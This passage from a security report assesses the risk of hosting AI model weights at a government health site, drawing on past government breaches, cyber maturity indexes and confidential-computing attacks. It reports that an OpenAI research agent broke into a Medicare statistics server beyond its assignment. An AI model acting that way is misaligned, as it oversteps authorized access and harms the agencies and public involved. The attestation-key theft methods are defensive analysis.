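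They entered about 14 months before the destructive attack of July 2022, through a Microsoft SharePoint server that faced the internet. The flaw they used has a 2019 catalog number, so it was probably about two years old by then. What followed was slow and fairly ordinary:

| Time after entry | What the intruders did |
|---|---|
| Days to two months | Installed hidden control pages on the server and moved to other machines, mainly with Windows remote desktop |
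| One to six months | Used a stolen email account to search mailboxes, then created a new account and gave it administrator rights over the email system |
| About eight months | Sent out roughly 3 to 20 gigabytes, probably email |
| Twelve to fourteen months | Logged in through the government's remote access system with two stolen accounts and collected more passwords |
| About fourteen months | Encrypted files across the network, then wiped disks over about eight hours |

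The second row is an example of the directory problem. Intruders who can create administrator accounts don't need to steal passwords. If a serving machine had trusted accounts from that system, the intruders could have given themselves access to the weights.

Fourteen months would also have been enough time to copy a large model. At 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would move more than 4 terabytes, enough for the whole 3.6-terabyte model without compression. With the 0.1% daily chance of detection that Brown and colleagues assumed, an intruder would have about a 65% chance of going undetected for 14 months. At 5% per day, the chance would be practically zero. The Albanian case fits the 0.1% rate much better, but it is a single case, and people heard about it partly because the intruders lasted so long.

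The defenders responded once the encryption started, and the attackers then switched to wiping disks. A response can therefore provoke an intruder into doing more damage. Staff at a serving site should decide in advance which machines to cut off first and assume the intruder will notice.

The FBI and CISA also found that the encryption program was signed with a certificate issued to a Kuwaiti telecoms company. The disk driver used for wiping was a legitimate commercial product, and its listed certificates include one in Nvidia's name. An operator who lets any software with a recognized signature run on the serving machines could have allowed both. Allowing only specific versions of specific programs is safer, and it is practical on machines that only serve a model.

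The FBI and CISA report another wave of attacks in September, using similar methods and malware, shortly after Albania publicly blamed Iran and cut diplomatic ties. Two months after a national crisis, Albania was still vulnerable to familiar techniques, as Costa Rica had been that spring. A developer that reopens a site soon after a breach should not assume that the host government's ministries have fixed their own security problems.

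### Australia and the United States, 2026

Australia and the United States have much stronger reputations for cyber defense. Early on June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls it the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

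The agent, an internal model without the usual safeguards, had been assigned to research medical spending, and nobody had told it to attack anything. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails tabled in parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found that the Medicare server would carry out instructions sent through its public reporting page, without an account or password. The agent read parts of the program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information.

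The test file matters because an intruder who can write files and run instructions on a server can often alter the information it provides to users. If the ministry's model uses data from a statistics portal like this one, an intruder could change the model's answers without altering the model itself.

Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, learned of the break-in from OpenAI:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
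|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks in |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team documents the incident after reviewing billions of agent runs |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia keeps for tips from the public |
| September 11 | Staff open the email almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| September 15 | Staff confirm that the flaw is real |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office and the national cyber coordinator learn of the incident |
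| September 23 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes it public |

The agency had a round-the-clock security center, yet nobody warned it for 83 days. OpenAI bears much of the blame. The company apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said it should have handled its response better. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the company said it had wanted to investigate first and give the government a full account. They also report that the agents had breached a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales and the health department in Victoria.

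A developer should worry most about the unread email. If the developer discovers that someone is using the ministry's accounts to attack the serving machines and writes to the ministry's public inbox, the message could go unread for eight hours. In that time, a thief could send out 3.6 terabytes over an open one-gigabit connection, enough for four full copies of the weights. An egress limit would prevent that, and so would a named official with a phone that somebody answers at night, which costs almost nothing.

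Australia's government was at least able to respond once it knew about the hack. Albanese said there had been no "broader compromises" of government networks, and CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports that the government ordered departments to urgently review the security of outdated systems. The government also accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review. But it did not publish the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), a blog post that cites the Guardian. So outsiders can't check how close the agent came to anything more sensitive.

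Of the intrusions in the United States that became public in November, the most relevant to a hosted model affected the CIA and at least two other spy agencies. The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, reports that hackers got into a system for analyzing public material. People familiar with the matter said that classified material was not at risk. If they are right, the agencies, which are highly attractive targets, had kept the breached system separate from their secrets, making this the strongest example here of separation working. However, the evidence comes from anonymous sources who spoke soon after the breach was discovered.

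The hackers apparently used Artex, an AI tool that a Chinese engineer had released for defensive work. Greig (2026), in *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident*, explains that Artex can use any large language model to automate several stages of an intrusion. Some early signs pointed to China, but investigators had not established who was responsible. Attribution can be harder when the tool is freely available.

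FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes unit, suffered a separate intrusion into what it called a limited subset of its systems. Greig reports that investigators had found no evidence that its main databases were breached. FinCEN took some systems offline itself, and Markovic (2026) reports in *US agency tracking money laundering is latest casualty* that this appears to have disrupted one of the channels banks use to send reports. Filings and updates due between November 18 and December 29 got a new deadline of December 30.

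That failure was orderly because banks could still use the filing website, had a hotline for urgent reports, and knew the new deadline. Costa Rica's tax authority also postponed deadlines in 2022, but customs stopped working and officials had no comparable way to keep trade moving normally. A ministry can prepare for such a disruption at modest cost by deciding which tasks its clinics would do by hand and for how long.

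Isolation did not guarantee availability in the US either. The National Security Agency's internal classified network was down for days in November, and officials said no cyberattack was involved. An outage at an isolated site can leave the clinics without service even if the weights stay secure.

### How much these breaches say about a hosted model

None of these incidents involved model weights, so using them to judge a hosting site requires some speculation. The table below gives judgments about what would probably have happened if the ministry's model had been involved in four of them.

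| Breach | Model in the government's own data center | Model in a separately run cloud region |
|---|---|---|
| Costa Rica's health service | Probably offline with everything else | Running, but with no patient records to read |
| Indonesia's data center | Encrypted or unreachable; fine-tuned weights perhaps lost | Running, but only for clinics whose logins and records are elsewhere |
| Albania's government network | Weights possibly exposed for months to intruders with administrator rights | Conversations exposed through stolen accounts |
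| Australia's Medicare portal | Safe only if the portal could not reach the serving machines | Weights unaffected; answers at risk if the model uses the portal's data |

The right-hand column contains several failures of the service but no theft of weights. For theft over a network that starts with a government breach, the risk is a product of three chances:

chance of theft = chance that someone breaches the government network × chance that a path leads from there to the weights × chance that the thief copies them out unnoticed

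In an invented example, a weak government has a 30% chance per year of a serious breach and a strong one has a 10% chance. After a breach, the attacker finds a path to the weights 50% of the time if the model is in a shared state data center and 1% of the time if it is in a separate region. An attacker who finds a path gets the weights out half the time. The yearly risk of theft is then 7.5% in the weak country's shared data center, 2.5% in the strong country's, and 0.15% in a separate region in the weak country. With these numbers, the choice of data center affects the risk far more than the choice of country.

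Past breaches help in estimating the first chance and, to a lesser extent, the third. They help very little with the second, which depends on how the developer and operator build the site. A developer that estimates the product of all three from a government's breach record may therefore reject a well-separated site in a country with publicized breaches, or accept a poorly separated one in a country with a good reputation.

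The sample is also biased toward attacks that the attackers made known. Conti and Hive did so because they wanted payment. HomeLand Justice posted videos of its attack on Albania and held a poll on which stolen documents to release next. If its hackers had left quietly after taking the email in the eighth month of the intrusion, the public might never have heard of them. Thieves who wanted weights would have good reason to leave quietly too.

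The number of known breaches also can't be used to rank countries' security. The United States has many agencies, a large press and officials who talk to reporters. According to Greig, the departments of Defense, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture all suffered outages or data breaches from cyberattacks in 2026. A government that faces fewer reporters and has no duty to disclose breaches might have had just as many and announced none.

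The countries do seem to differ in what happened after the break-in. Intruders got into government systems in all five, and in both Albania and Australia they came through a flaw in a server open to the internet. In the three countries with weaker defenses, the attacks stopped services across much of the government, while the known damage in Australia and the US was narrower. This fits the idea that weak institutions are worse mainly at containing an intrusion and recovering from it.

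But the attackers also had different goals. The hackers in Albania set out to destroy data, while the OpenAI agent was looking for figures on medical spending and had no reason to shut anything down. The US investigations were only days old when the reports appeared, and early accounts of a breach often turn out to be too optimistic. The attackers in 2022 also had nothing like Artex. Weak institutions probably explain part of the difference in damage, but five cases are too few to show how much.

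These accounts are fairly solid evidence that the ministry's service will probably fail at some point if its records, logins and backups depend on poorly defended state systems, wherever the weights are. The evidence is much thinner on the developer's risk that someone will carry the weights out of the building. None of the accounts describes a bribed technician or a failed prosecution, so they don't show how much a weak police force adds to that risk.

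## Do national cyber maturity scores show where hosting is safe?

A high national cyber maturity score offers little assurance about any particular data center, though a low score is a useful warning. Several organizations publish these scores, which rate a country's cybersecurity laws, institutions and capacities. A developer may look for one because a list of known breaches is a poor guide to a country's defenses. SecureWorld's *Top Countries in Cybersecurity* (2026), an article for security professionals, suggests using such rankings to help decide where to locate digital infrastructure. That would be a mistake for a site like the health ministry's, because the scores mostly record what a government has set up on paper.

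### Three ways to score a country

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, has rated countries on cybersecurity since 2015. Its *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024* (2024) is the fifth edition and covers 194 countries. The index has five parts, which ITU calls pillars: legal measures, technical measures, organization, capacity development (mainly training and awareness) and cooperation. In most countries an official answers 83 questions with yes, partly or no, and attaches evidence such as a link or a document. ITU staff check the evidence and look up the answers themselves if a government doesn't take part.

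Each pillar is worth 20 points:

pillar score = 20 × sum of (answer × weight of the question)

A country earns a question's full weight for a yes and nothing for a no. ITU set the weights by averaging experts' suggestions. Because ITU adds up the pillar scores, a high score on one pillar can make up for a low score on another. A country with full marks on the other four pillars could miss a quarter of the technical points and still reach the top tier, which starts at 95 out of 100. It could miss three-quarters of them and still reach the second tier, which starts at 85.

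The average country scored 65.7. Countries did best on legal measures and worst on technical measures and capacity development, the pillars most relevant to a hosting site. According to ITU's press release for the index, *Countries strengthening cybersecurity efforts, but increased action still required* (2024), 46 countries reached Tier 1, 29 reached Tier 2, 49 reached Tier 3 (scores from 55 to 85), and the other 70 scored below 55.

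As of December 2026, the latest Global Cybersecurity Index ratings are based on answers from 2023 and 2024. ITU's *Invitation to participate in the sixth edition of the Global Cybersecurity Index* (2026) schedules data collection for August to December 2026 and tentatively sets publication for late 2027.

The e-Governance Academy, an Estonian organization, produces the National Cyber Security Index (NCSI). The index has 49 indicators in 12 areas, and a country earns points for each indicator it can support with public evidence, such as a law or an official website. Its score is the percentage of available points it earns. At least two of the academy's experts review each entry, and they update entries whenever new evidence arrives.

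A government can lose points under this system by keeping a document secret. The e-Governance Academy's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that evidence earns points only if it is public, although an official statement is enough for a few indicators. In the academy's *Singapore* (2025), the country gets zero for a policy coordination body and an action plan, which leaves it with 9 of 15 points for cybersecurity policy. Bahrain also gets 9 points for policy in the academy's *Bahrain* (2024).

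Governments also tend to have laws before they have crisis plans. Marit Lani leads the NCSI, which now covers 154 countries. Her *Building cyber resilience* reports that the global average is highest for protection of personal data (76.6%) and lowest for cyber crisis management (31.8%).

The third system, the Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model from a University of Oxford research center, works more like a consultation. Reviewers talk with officials, police, companies and civil groups in a country, then place each aspect of its cyber capacity at one of five stages, from "start-up" to "dynamic". The model gives no overall score for ranking countries. These reviews can reveal problems that documents would not, but they depend on how frankly people speak in front of their government. The Global Forum on Cyber Expertise lists the Oxford model alongside the two indexes and a framework that EU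 governments use to assess themselves. The latest version of that framework, ENISA's *National Capabilities Assessment Framework 2.0* (2026), groups its indicators under capacity building, cooperation, governance and regulation, so it too describes a government's efforts as a whole.

### What a host needs to know

ITU warns that its index "does not measure the quality of actions", only whether they are in place, partly in place or missing. This is the index's main limitation, because the quality of those actions matters most to a developer deciding whether to put weights in a building.

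| What the developer needs to know | Nearest thing in the scores | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| How long an intruder would go unnoticed | Whether the country has a national incident response team | The team may hear of a break-in only when the operator reports it |
| How quickly staff patch known flaws | Whether the law tells operators to manage cyber risks | A legal duty doesn't show that anyone carries it out |
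| Who vetted the people with access | Whether the country trains security professionals | A skilled technician can still take a bribe |
| Whether responders can act without a minister's permission | Which agency is formally responsible | A formal mandate may not settle who can order a disconnection |

Indonesia is an example of the last problem. The Lowy Institute's *Indonesia's cyber coordinator page not found* argues that the country has not decided who can give orders to whom during an incident. Until it does, foreign partners can offer only limited help, however good the technicians are. Such a country can still earn full marks for having a response team.

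ITU's report also cites some direct measurements of practice, made by the company Dreamlab Technologies, and they don't match the tiers very well. One measures adoption of DNSSEC, a safeguard that lets a computer check that it has received the true address of a website. In the Asia-Pacific region, which has 11 Tier 1 countries, 1.52% of providers had adopted it, compared with 13.13% in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics with no Tier 1 countries. This is weak evidence because it covers a single safeguard averaged over whole regions, but it suggests that commitments and practice can differ.

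Websites can publish a file called security.txt that tells anyone who finds a flaw whom to contact, but in one measurement, fewer than 0.7% of sites worldwide had one. This is relevant to the delay in reading OpenAI's warning to Australia.

### A small test against past breaches

The table below gives both ratings for the five countries whose breaches are described above and for six other possible hosts. Most NCSI scores come from one undated e-Governance Academy listing of 104 countries. Indonesia's score is for 2025 and comes from The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia tumbles in cybersecurity ranking* (2026), which also reports that Malaysia ranks higher.

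| Country | ITU tier, 2024 | NCSI score | Breach of government systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costa Rica | 3 | 48.33 | 2022 |
| Indonesia | 1 | 47.50 | 2024 |
| Albania | 2 | 85.00 | 2021–2022 |
| Australia | 1 | 87.50 | 2026 |
| United States | 1 | 84.17 | 2026 |
| Singapore | 1 | 85.00 | Not examined here |
| Saudi Arabia | 1 | 59.17 | Not examined here |
| Malaysia | 1 | Above Indonesia's | Not examined here |
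| United Arab Emirates | 1 | Not in the listing | Not examined here |
| India | 1 | Not in the listing | Not examined here |
| Kenya | 1 | Not in the listing | Not examined here |

ITU's rating of Indonesia would have badly misled a developer. On September 12, 2024, twelve weeks after the attack on the national data center, ITU published an index that placed Indonesia in Tier 1, labelled "role-modelling", with a score of at least 95. The government may have submitted its answers before the attack, but they covered the same government that lacked basic backups, and the tier did not reflect that.

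The NCSI did somewhat better, but only for readers who looked beyond the total score. In April 2023, 14 months before the attack, the e-Governance Academy (2023) gave Indonesia 49 of 77 points. Indonesia got full marks for protecting essential services, based entirely on one presidential regulation. It earned one of those points, for regular security checks, because an article of the regulation requires a yearly audit, and it did not have to show that an audit had taken place.

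In the same profile, Indonesia scored zero for both a cyber crisis plan and a binding public-sector security standard. Both gaps are consistent with the confused response in 2024, but together they lowered Indonesia's score by only 2 points, as much as its lack of a doctoral program in cybersecurity did. None of the indicators covered backups.

Indonesia's score then fell from 63.64 in 2023 to 47.50 in 2025, and its rank fell from 48th to 84th. It's hard to tell how much of this reflects weaker security, because the e-Governance Academy introduced a new version of its method in December 2023, with different indicators, weights and criteria. Ranks also shift as other countries join or improve. Singapore has dropped from 15th to 28th and Bahrain from 45th to 71st, though neither country's score has changed.

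Costa Rica is the strongest evidence in favor of the scores. OODA Loop, a security news and analysis site, noted in 2022 that the country ranked 59th on the NCSI when the Conti gang attacked, and was particularly weak in threat analysis and in protecting digital and essential services. It thought this weakness might have attracted the gang. That is possible, but Peru ranked lower, at 81st, and the only attack there that OODA Loop describes was on the country's intelligence directorate. A low rank was a reasonable sign of vulnerability, but it didn't predict where the worst attack would happen.

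Both of Albania's ratings in the table almost certainly date from after the July 2022 attack, so they may reflect repairs made because of it. Albania's NCSI score equals Singapore's, but we can't count this as another failure of the scores, because we can't tell from later ratings whether a score in 2021 would have given anyone reason to worry.

Australia and the United States had top ratings before their breaches in 2026. The known damage was narrow, so it would be unfair to call those ratings wrong. But a developer could not have learned from any rating that a warning could go unopened in an Australian inbox for almost 36 hours.

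ITU's index doesn't help in choosing among the six other possible hosts, because it puts them all in the same tier. Al Defaiya's *UAE Leads Globally in Cybersecurity, Earning ‘Pioneering Model’ Title* (2024) reports that the UAE met all of the index's criteria. ITU cautions that even a perfect score doesn't mean a country has finished the work.

The NCSI does separate some of them, with Singapore about 26 points ahead of Saudi Arabia, but it often disagrees with ITU. Bahrain is in ITU's top tier but scores 60.83 on the NCSI. Moldova is in ITU's third tier, yet SecureWorld's February 2026 list ranks it fifth in the world on the NCSI, 24 places above the United States. SecureWorld attributes the low American rank partly to a federal system that relies on voluntary rules in some sectors, and concedes that the index may not reflect a country's overall capabilities. Neither index should decide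 where a developer hosts, because the choice could change with the index used.

The e-Governance Academy also compares each country's score with its level of digital development. This comparison seems no more useful than the score alone, although a heavily digital state with weak defenses does have more to lose. Costa Rica's score was 18 points below its digital development level, which fits what happened there, but Saudi Arabia's gap was almost identical and Albania's score was 23 points above its level.

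### Why nobody should settle this by counting incidents

Looking at eleven countries picked for their relevance can reveal a bad rating, but measuring how well scores predict breaches would take a comparison across many countries and years. ITU's report compares its scores with internet development, not with breaches. It lists how to evaluate the effectiveness of capacity building in the short term as an open research question.

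The reporting problem would distort such a comparison. Suppose a well-defended country suffers 10 serious breaches and discloses 8, while a poorly defended one suffers 30 and discloses 3. Public reports would show almost three times as many breaches in the well-defended country. Laws that require breach reporting probably make this bias worse, because they raise both a country's score and its number of known breaches. Rich, highly digital countries also have more systems to attack and more worth stealing. A study could therefore find that high scores go with more incidents even if the measures behind the scores work well.

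The e-Governance Academy describes the NCSI as a tool for building national capacity, and ITU wants governments to use its index to find gaps, so both can also fairly say that they never meant their scores as a guide for choosing data centers. ITU stopped ranking countries in 2024, on its member states' instructions, partly because the differences between scores can be smaller than the errors in them. The e-Governance Academy still displays a ranking it calculated from ITU's published scores, with a note that ITU doesn't endorse it.

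A checklist is the right tool for finding gaps that a government can fix. For example, a finance ministry that learns it has no crisis plan can write one. Another strength of the NCSI is that anyone can inspect its evidence. EU Cyber Direct's *Good Cyber Story* explains that the academy built it partly because many other indexes did not publish their full method, criteria or evidence.

Low scores also deserve more weight than high ones, because they can reflect gaps that a site's operator can't fill. ITU found 55 countries with no national incident response team, and a ministry in one of them has nobody obvious to call when a break-in spreads beyond its own network. A country that hasn't criminalized computer intrusion will struggle to deter a technician considering a bribe. A developer should still check whether a low NCSI score reflects a missing institution or just an unpublished document.

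A high national cyber maturity score is weak evidence that a government breach is unlikely. It is almost no evidence about whether a breach would give attackers access to the weights, or whether anyone would notice the weights being copied.

### Evidence from the site itself

Audits are the easiest evidence to get, and some possible hosts already require them for important organizations. NACSA, Malaysia's national cyber security agency, expects critical infrastructure operators to hold ISO/IEC 27001 certification or an equivalent, and to have incident response procedures. It still refers to the 2013 edition of ISO/IEC 27001, which a 2022 edition has replaced. Singapore announced in March 2026 that it would require its Cyber Trust Mark certification for critical infrastructure, according to RSIS (2026), a Singaporean school of international studies. The UAE Government's *National Cyber Security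 Accreditation Program* applies a baseline to government bodies and the security companies that serve them.

A security certificate is more informative than a national score because it covers a named organization, but it has some of the same weakness. An ISO/IEC 27001 auditor checks that the organization has a working system for managing its risks, and only within a scope the organization chose. That scope might include the operator's head office but not the data hall. The developer should ask for the scope, the auditor's findings and a list of unresolved problems. An operator's unwillingness to share anything beyond the certificate may be a warning sign.

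Red-team tests, in which hired attackers try to break in, come much closer to showing whether a site is safe. No national score could have revealed the difference between the two American organizations in CISA's exercise. Before any real weights arrive at the ministry's site, the developer could test directly for weight theft by loading the serving machines with a file of random numbers as large as the model and paying testers to get it out. The testers would record how long they went undetected, how much data they got out and who eventually noticed. One team should start from a doctor's account and another from a cleaner's badge.

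One good result is not enough, because even if staff catch the testers in ten out of ten separate exercises, the true chance of missing an intruder could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). Testers also have a limited budget and must follow rules, while a foreign intelligence service can wait a year. An operator that hires its own testers has an interest in an easy test, so the developer should choose the testers and receive the full report.

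Response exercises cover what happens after someone raises the alarm. ITU found that many national response teams joined regional drills but did not organize any at home, so a country's participation in drills may not show how its own agencies work together. A useful exercise for the ministry would begin with a call at three in the morning about a misused account. The organizers would time the ministry's answer, check whether anyone present has authority to disconnect the model, and then have staff restore the fine-tuned weights from the backup site. In GovInsider's *Can the Indonesian government secure its growing number of digital systems?*, Sulistyo, a deputy at Indonesia's cyber agency, draws a related lesson from the 2024 attack, calling for security from the outset and throughout a system's life, and for readiness to restore services after an attack.

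This evidence goes out of date, probably faster than a national score does. A site that passed every test in January may have a new cleaning contractor or a new link to the ministry's directory by June. The contract should therefore let the developer repeat the tests after any such change, and withdraw the weights if the operator refuses.

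## Can encryption and attested hardware protect weights from an untrusted host?

Encryption and attested hardware can keep weights from an operator who controls a site's software and network, if the chips have no serious flaws, but they don't reliably stop someone who can open the server. They would still be a big improvement for the health ministry's site, because test results go out of date and the developer can't watch the operator's administrators every day.

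In confidential computing, the hardware sets aside a protected area that even the machine's own operating system can't read. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic, is a detailed design for serving a model this way. It assumes that the attacker controls every machine, disk and network link outside the protected area. The weights still have to be decrypted inside it, because methods of computing directly on encrypted data are too immature for large models.

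### One session at the ministry's site

The developer first writes a loader, a program that will run in the protected area, decrypt the weights and answer questions. The loader contains no secrets, so the developer, the operator and the ministry can all read its source code. Ideally, each of them can also compile it and get an identical file, because anyone who built it alone could add a function that leaks weights or patient data. The developer then records the program's fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. A dishonest operator can't change the loader without being detected but can search its code for bugs. If a bug lets an attacker use a malformed request to run code inside the protected area, the fingerprint will still match, because it only identifies the software and doesn't show whether it is safe.

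The developer encrypts the weights at its own site and sends them to storage at the data center. The operator can copy the encrypted file and keep it for years, in case the key leaks or someone breaks the encryption. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against protecting too many copies of a model with the same key. They also warn that weight files are so large that one key may encrypt more data than its cipher can safely handle.

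When the operator starts the machine, the hardware performs attestation: it takes fingerprints of the startup software, the operating system and the loader, and signs the list with a key that only the hardware holds. The signed document also contains a public key that the loader has just created. If the operator starts a different program, its fingerprint will be wrong. A subtler attack is to start the right program in debug mode, which lets outsiders inspect its memory, so the developer has to make sure that no machine in debug mode can get the key that decrypts the weights.

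The loader sends the document to the developer's key service. The service checks the signature and fingerprints, then sends back the weights key encrypted with the loader's new public key, so only that loader can decrypt it. These messages cross the operator's network, so the operator can block them or try to impersonate either side. Impersonation may work if the loader doesn't check certificates properly.

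It also matters where the key service runs. If it runs in the operator's own cloud, the operator may be able to use it to decrypt the weights, and so may an intruder who takes over the developer's administrator account there and edits the access rules. A key service on the developer's own machines avoids this, though it is hard to build well. The developer can also keep the service offline except when a machine needs to load the weights, and log every request. (Who should approve those requests is a separate question.)

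The loader now decrypts the weights and passes them to the GPUs. With Nvidia's H100, the processor and the GPU can each have a protected area, and the weights are encrypted again while they move between them. Older GPUs can be attached to the processor's protected area instead, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic concede that this is "not airtight", because the weights cross the link unencrypted. The operator can't read the protected memory directly but can try to infer its contents from timing and other side effects. Encryption also can't stop the operator from switching the machine off.

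A clinic's software also checks the attestation document, then encrypts its question so that only the loader can read it. The answer comes back encrypted too. The operator can see when clinics connect and roughly how much they send, but not the patient's details. In a simpler design, the operator's servers decrypt the questions and pass them on. This still protects the weights but lets the operator read patients' details, so the ministry should ask which design it is getting. Neither design helps if someone steals a doctor's account. The first may also hide the questions from the developer, who would then need to run any checks for distillation inside the protected area.

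When the contract ends, or someone finds a flaw in the loader, the developer tells the key service to stop accepting that loader's fingerprint. If the developer forgets, an attacker can start the flawed version, obtain the key and exploit the flaw, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic call "bring your own vulnerable enclave". Blocking the fingerprint only stops future releases of the key. A machine that already has the weights in memory can keep using them until it restarts, unless the developer designed the loader to erase them when it can't renew its permission. An operator who has already extracted the key can still use it to decrypt the weights file.

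Irregular describes the result as a service in which no party needs to trust another with its confidential information. This is roughly true of the developer, the ministry and the operator, but all three must trust the chipmakers and everyone who handled the machines before they were installed. The chipmakers' hardware must measure software correctly and keep its signing keys secret.

### What the protected area leaves out

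Confidential computing restricts who can read a GPU's memory, but it leaves the weights there unencrypted. Jain and colleagues explain that a GPU reads the weights at every step of generating an answer, and decrypting them each time would slow it too much. Someone who bypasses the access controls by probing the hardware or tampering with its firmware could therefore still read the weights.

Confidential computing also has a size limit. Jain and colleagues identify Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a single rack of linked GPUs, as the largest system it can cover as one unit. It does not protect traffic between racks, and one unprotected machine is enough to break a cluster's protection. The ministry could probably fit its model in one modern rack, so this is a bigger problem for large services and for sites that mix old and new hardware.

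Speed is a smaller concern. Jain and colleagues say most inference runs without confidential computing, and they cite measurements showing that it adds about 10% to 20% to response times. A clinic that now waits 10 seconds for a summary would wait 11 or 12, which seems acceptable for protecting patient files.

A more serious weakness is that the GPU relies on the processor next to it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for resisting the most capable states, points out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the processor's protected area to isolate memory and verify code. An attack on an Intel or AMD processor can therefore undermine an Nvidia GPU's protection even if the GPU itself has no flaw.

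Commercial threat models exclude physical attacks, so chipmakers don't promise that the protected area will hold against someone who tampers with the machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that RAND's recommendation of confidential computing for SL4 and SL5 requires protection against physical attacks. A developer therefore can't reach SL4 just by buying servers with confidential computing switched on.

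### Attacks on protected hardware since 2025

Researchers published two practical physical attacks in 2025, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. Both use an interposer, a small device that sits between a memory module and its slot. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both to the way current processors encrypt their main memory. Writing the same data to the same address twice produces the same encrypted result. Someone watching the memory traffic can't read the data but can recognize repetitions, and TEE.fail uses these patterns to work out secret keys. Battering RAM instead makes several memory addresses lead to the same physical location and uses the overlap to extract secrets.

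*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a third attack, which used software alone to extract a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan, an older generation of server processors.

| Attack | Access needed | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Someone installs a device in the server | Secrets from the processor's protected area |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Someone installs a device in the server | Keys from Intel and AMD processors, including attestation keys |
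| EPYC Milan attack (2026) | Software only | The root secret behind the chip's attestation key |

The Hacker News (2025) reports that *TEE.fail*, by researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract attestation keys, some of them from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted. According to SecurityWeek, an attacker can use such keys to compromise Nvidia's GPU protection and run AI workloads without any of the safeguards.

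A stolen attestation key is dangerous because it lets a thief get the weights without reading them out of memory. The thief can write a false attestation document for a machine with no protected area, sign it with the stolen key and send it to the developer's key service. If the request passes any other checks, the service sends back the key that decrypts the weights, and the thief can use it on a copied weight file. The developer's logs would show a normal key release to an approved machine.

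The chipmakers have not fixed the problem. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue mitigations for TEE.fail. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* credits AMD with addressing some aspects of attacks on memory, but according to *TEE Anchor*, a real fix requires changing the processor's encryption engine. A site that buys today's processors will therefore probably have this weakness until it replaces them.

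Researchers carried out all of these attacks as demonstrations, and none involved a frontier model's weights. Still, the attacks show that the skill and equipment exist outside intelligence agencies. The Milan attack also shows that physical security alone is not enough, because a dishonest operator already controls the software around the protected area. A developer can reduce the risk of that attack by having its key service refuse older generations of chips.

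### Why guards and police still matter

The chipmakers' position makes sense for a large cloud company that guards its own buildings and mainly wants to protect customers from each other and from its own remote administrators. *TEE Anchor* makes the similar point that machines in tightly guarded data centers are harder to attack physically. At the ministry's site, though, the guards and technicians may work for the operator, whom the developer wanted to avoid trusting.

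A weak host country makes this worse because a site there can rely less on local background checks, guards and police. The device costs so little compared with a frontier model that its price won't deter anyone, so the site has to rely on how hard it is to get someone alone with a server for long enough to use the device.

The attacker may not need to enter the building, because attestation normally proves that a processor is genuine but not where it is. If the key service accepts any genuine processor of the right type, the attacker could buy a server, extract its attestation key at home and use that key to request the weights. The developer should therefore register each of the site's processors and release decryption keys only to those, so that the attacker would have to extract an attestation key from one of the ministry's own machines.

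Fitting an interposer requires removing a memory module, which in practice means shutting the server down. When the server restarts, it has to request the weights key again. The developer could treat every unexplained restart as a possible attack and withhold the key until someone it trusts has inspected the machine. This would cost little in a city with reliable electricity. Where the power fails every week, the developer would have to pay for frequent inspections, leave clinics waiting, or release the key after outages it can't explain. Backup generators would help protect the weights as well as the service by preventing many of these shutdowns.

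### Newer proposals

The Weight Custody Manifest is an attempt to standardize key release. OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, released it in September 2026 for developers whose customers want models on infrastructure they control, including sovereign deployments. An OPAQUE executive said that the manifest "protects the model from the customer". *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how it works. The machine requesting the weights first asks a key broker for a challenge, which is a single-use number. The machine's attestation must include that number, so an attacker can't reuse an old attestation. The broker then checks the signatures, whether the certificates have been revoked, and whether the software meets the developer's conditions. It releases the key only if every check passes, and the developer can later withdraw access.

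The public evidence for OPAQUE's system is thin. Its test suite has 91 cases, but they use synthetic attestation documents and skip the cryptographic checks on GPUs. The public demonstration runs the broker and the protected program together as one ordinary program, with a placeholder key. Passing the tests shows that the protocol's logic works, but gives little evidence about the security of any particular server. OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. Those are among the best-run data centers, so the result doesn't show how the system would hold up against a hostile host. Pogorelec also points out that checking a signature can't show whether an attacker has already extracted the signing key. The manifest is therefore as vulnerable to TEE.fail as any other form of key release.

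CloakLM, software by Jain and colleagues, scrambles the layout of weights in memory without encrypting anything. It loads the model's layers in random order, scatters their contents around the GPU's memory and fills the link between processor and GPU with meaningless traffic. An attacker who copies the raw memory gets fragments with no indication of how they fit together.

Researchers tested CloakLM by copying a GPU's memory and trying to rebuild the model. With ordinary serving software, they could reconstruct 11 gigabytes of a model in about eight hours. With CloakLM, they couldn't reconstruct even 64 megabytes in that time. They also simulated an attacker reading the data sent between the processor and GPU. Scrambling the order of the layers reduced the reconstructed model's accuracy from about 90% to 50%, no better than guessing, but this test used a small classifier with two possible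 answers.

The measured costs were low:

| Part of CloakLM | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Answering requests | No measurable delay |
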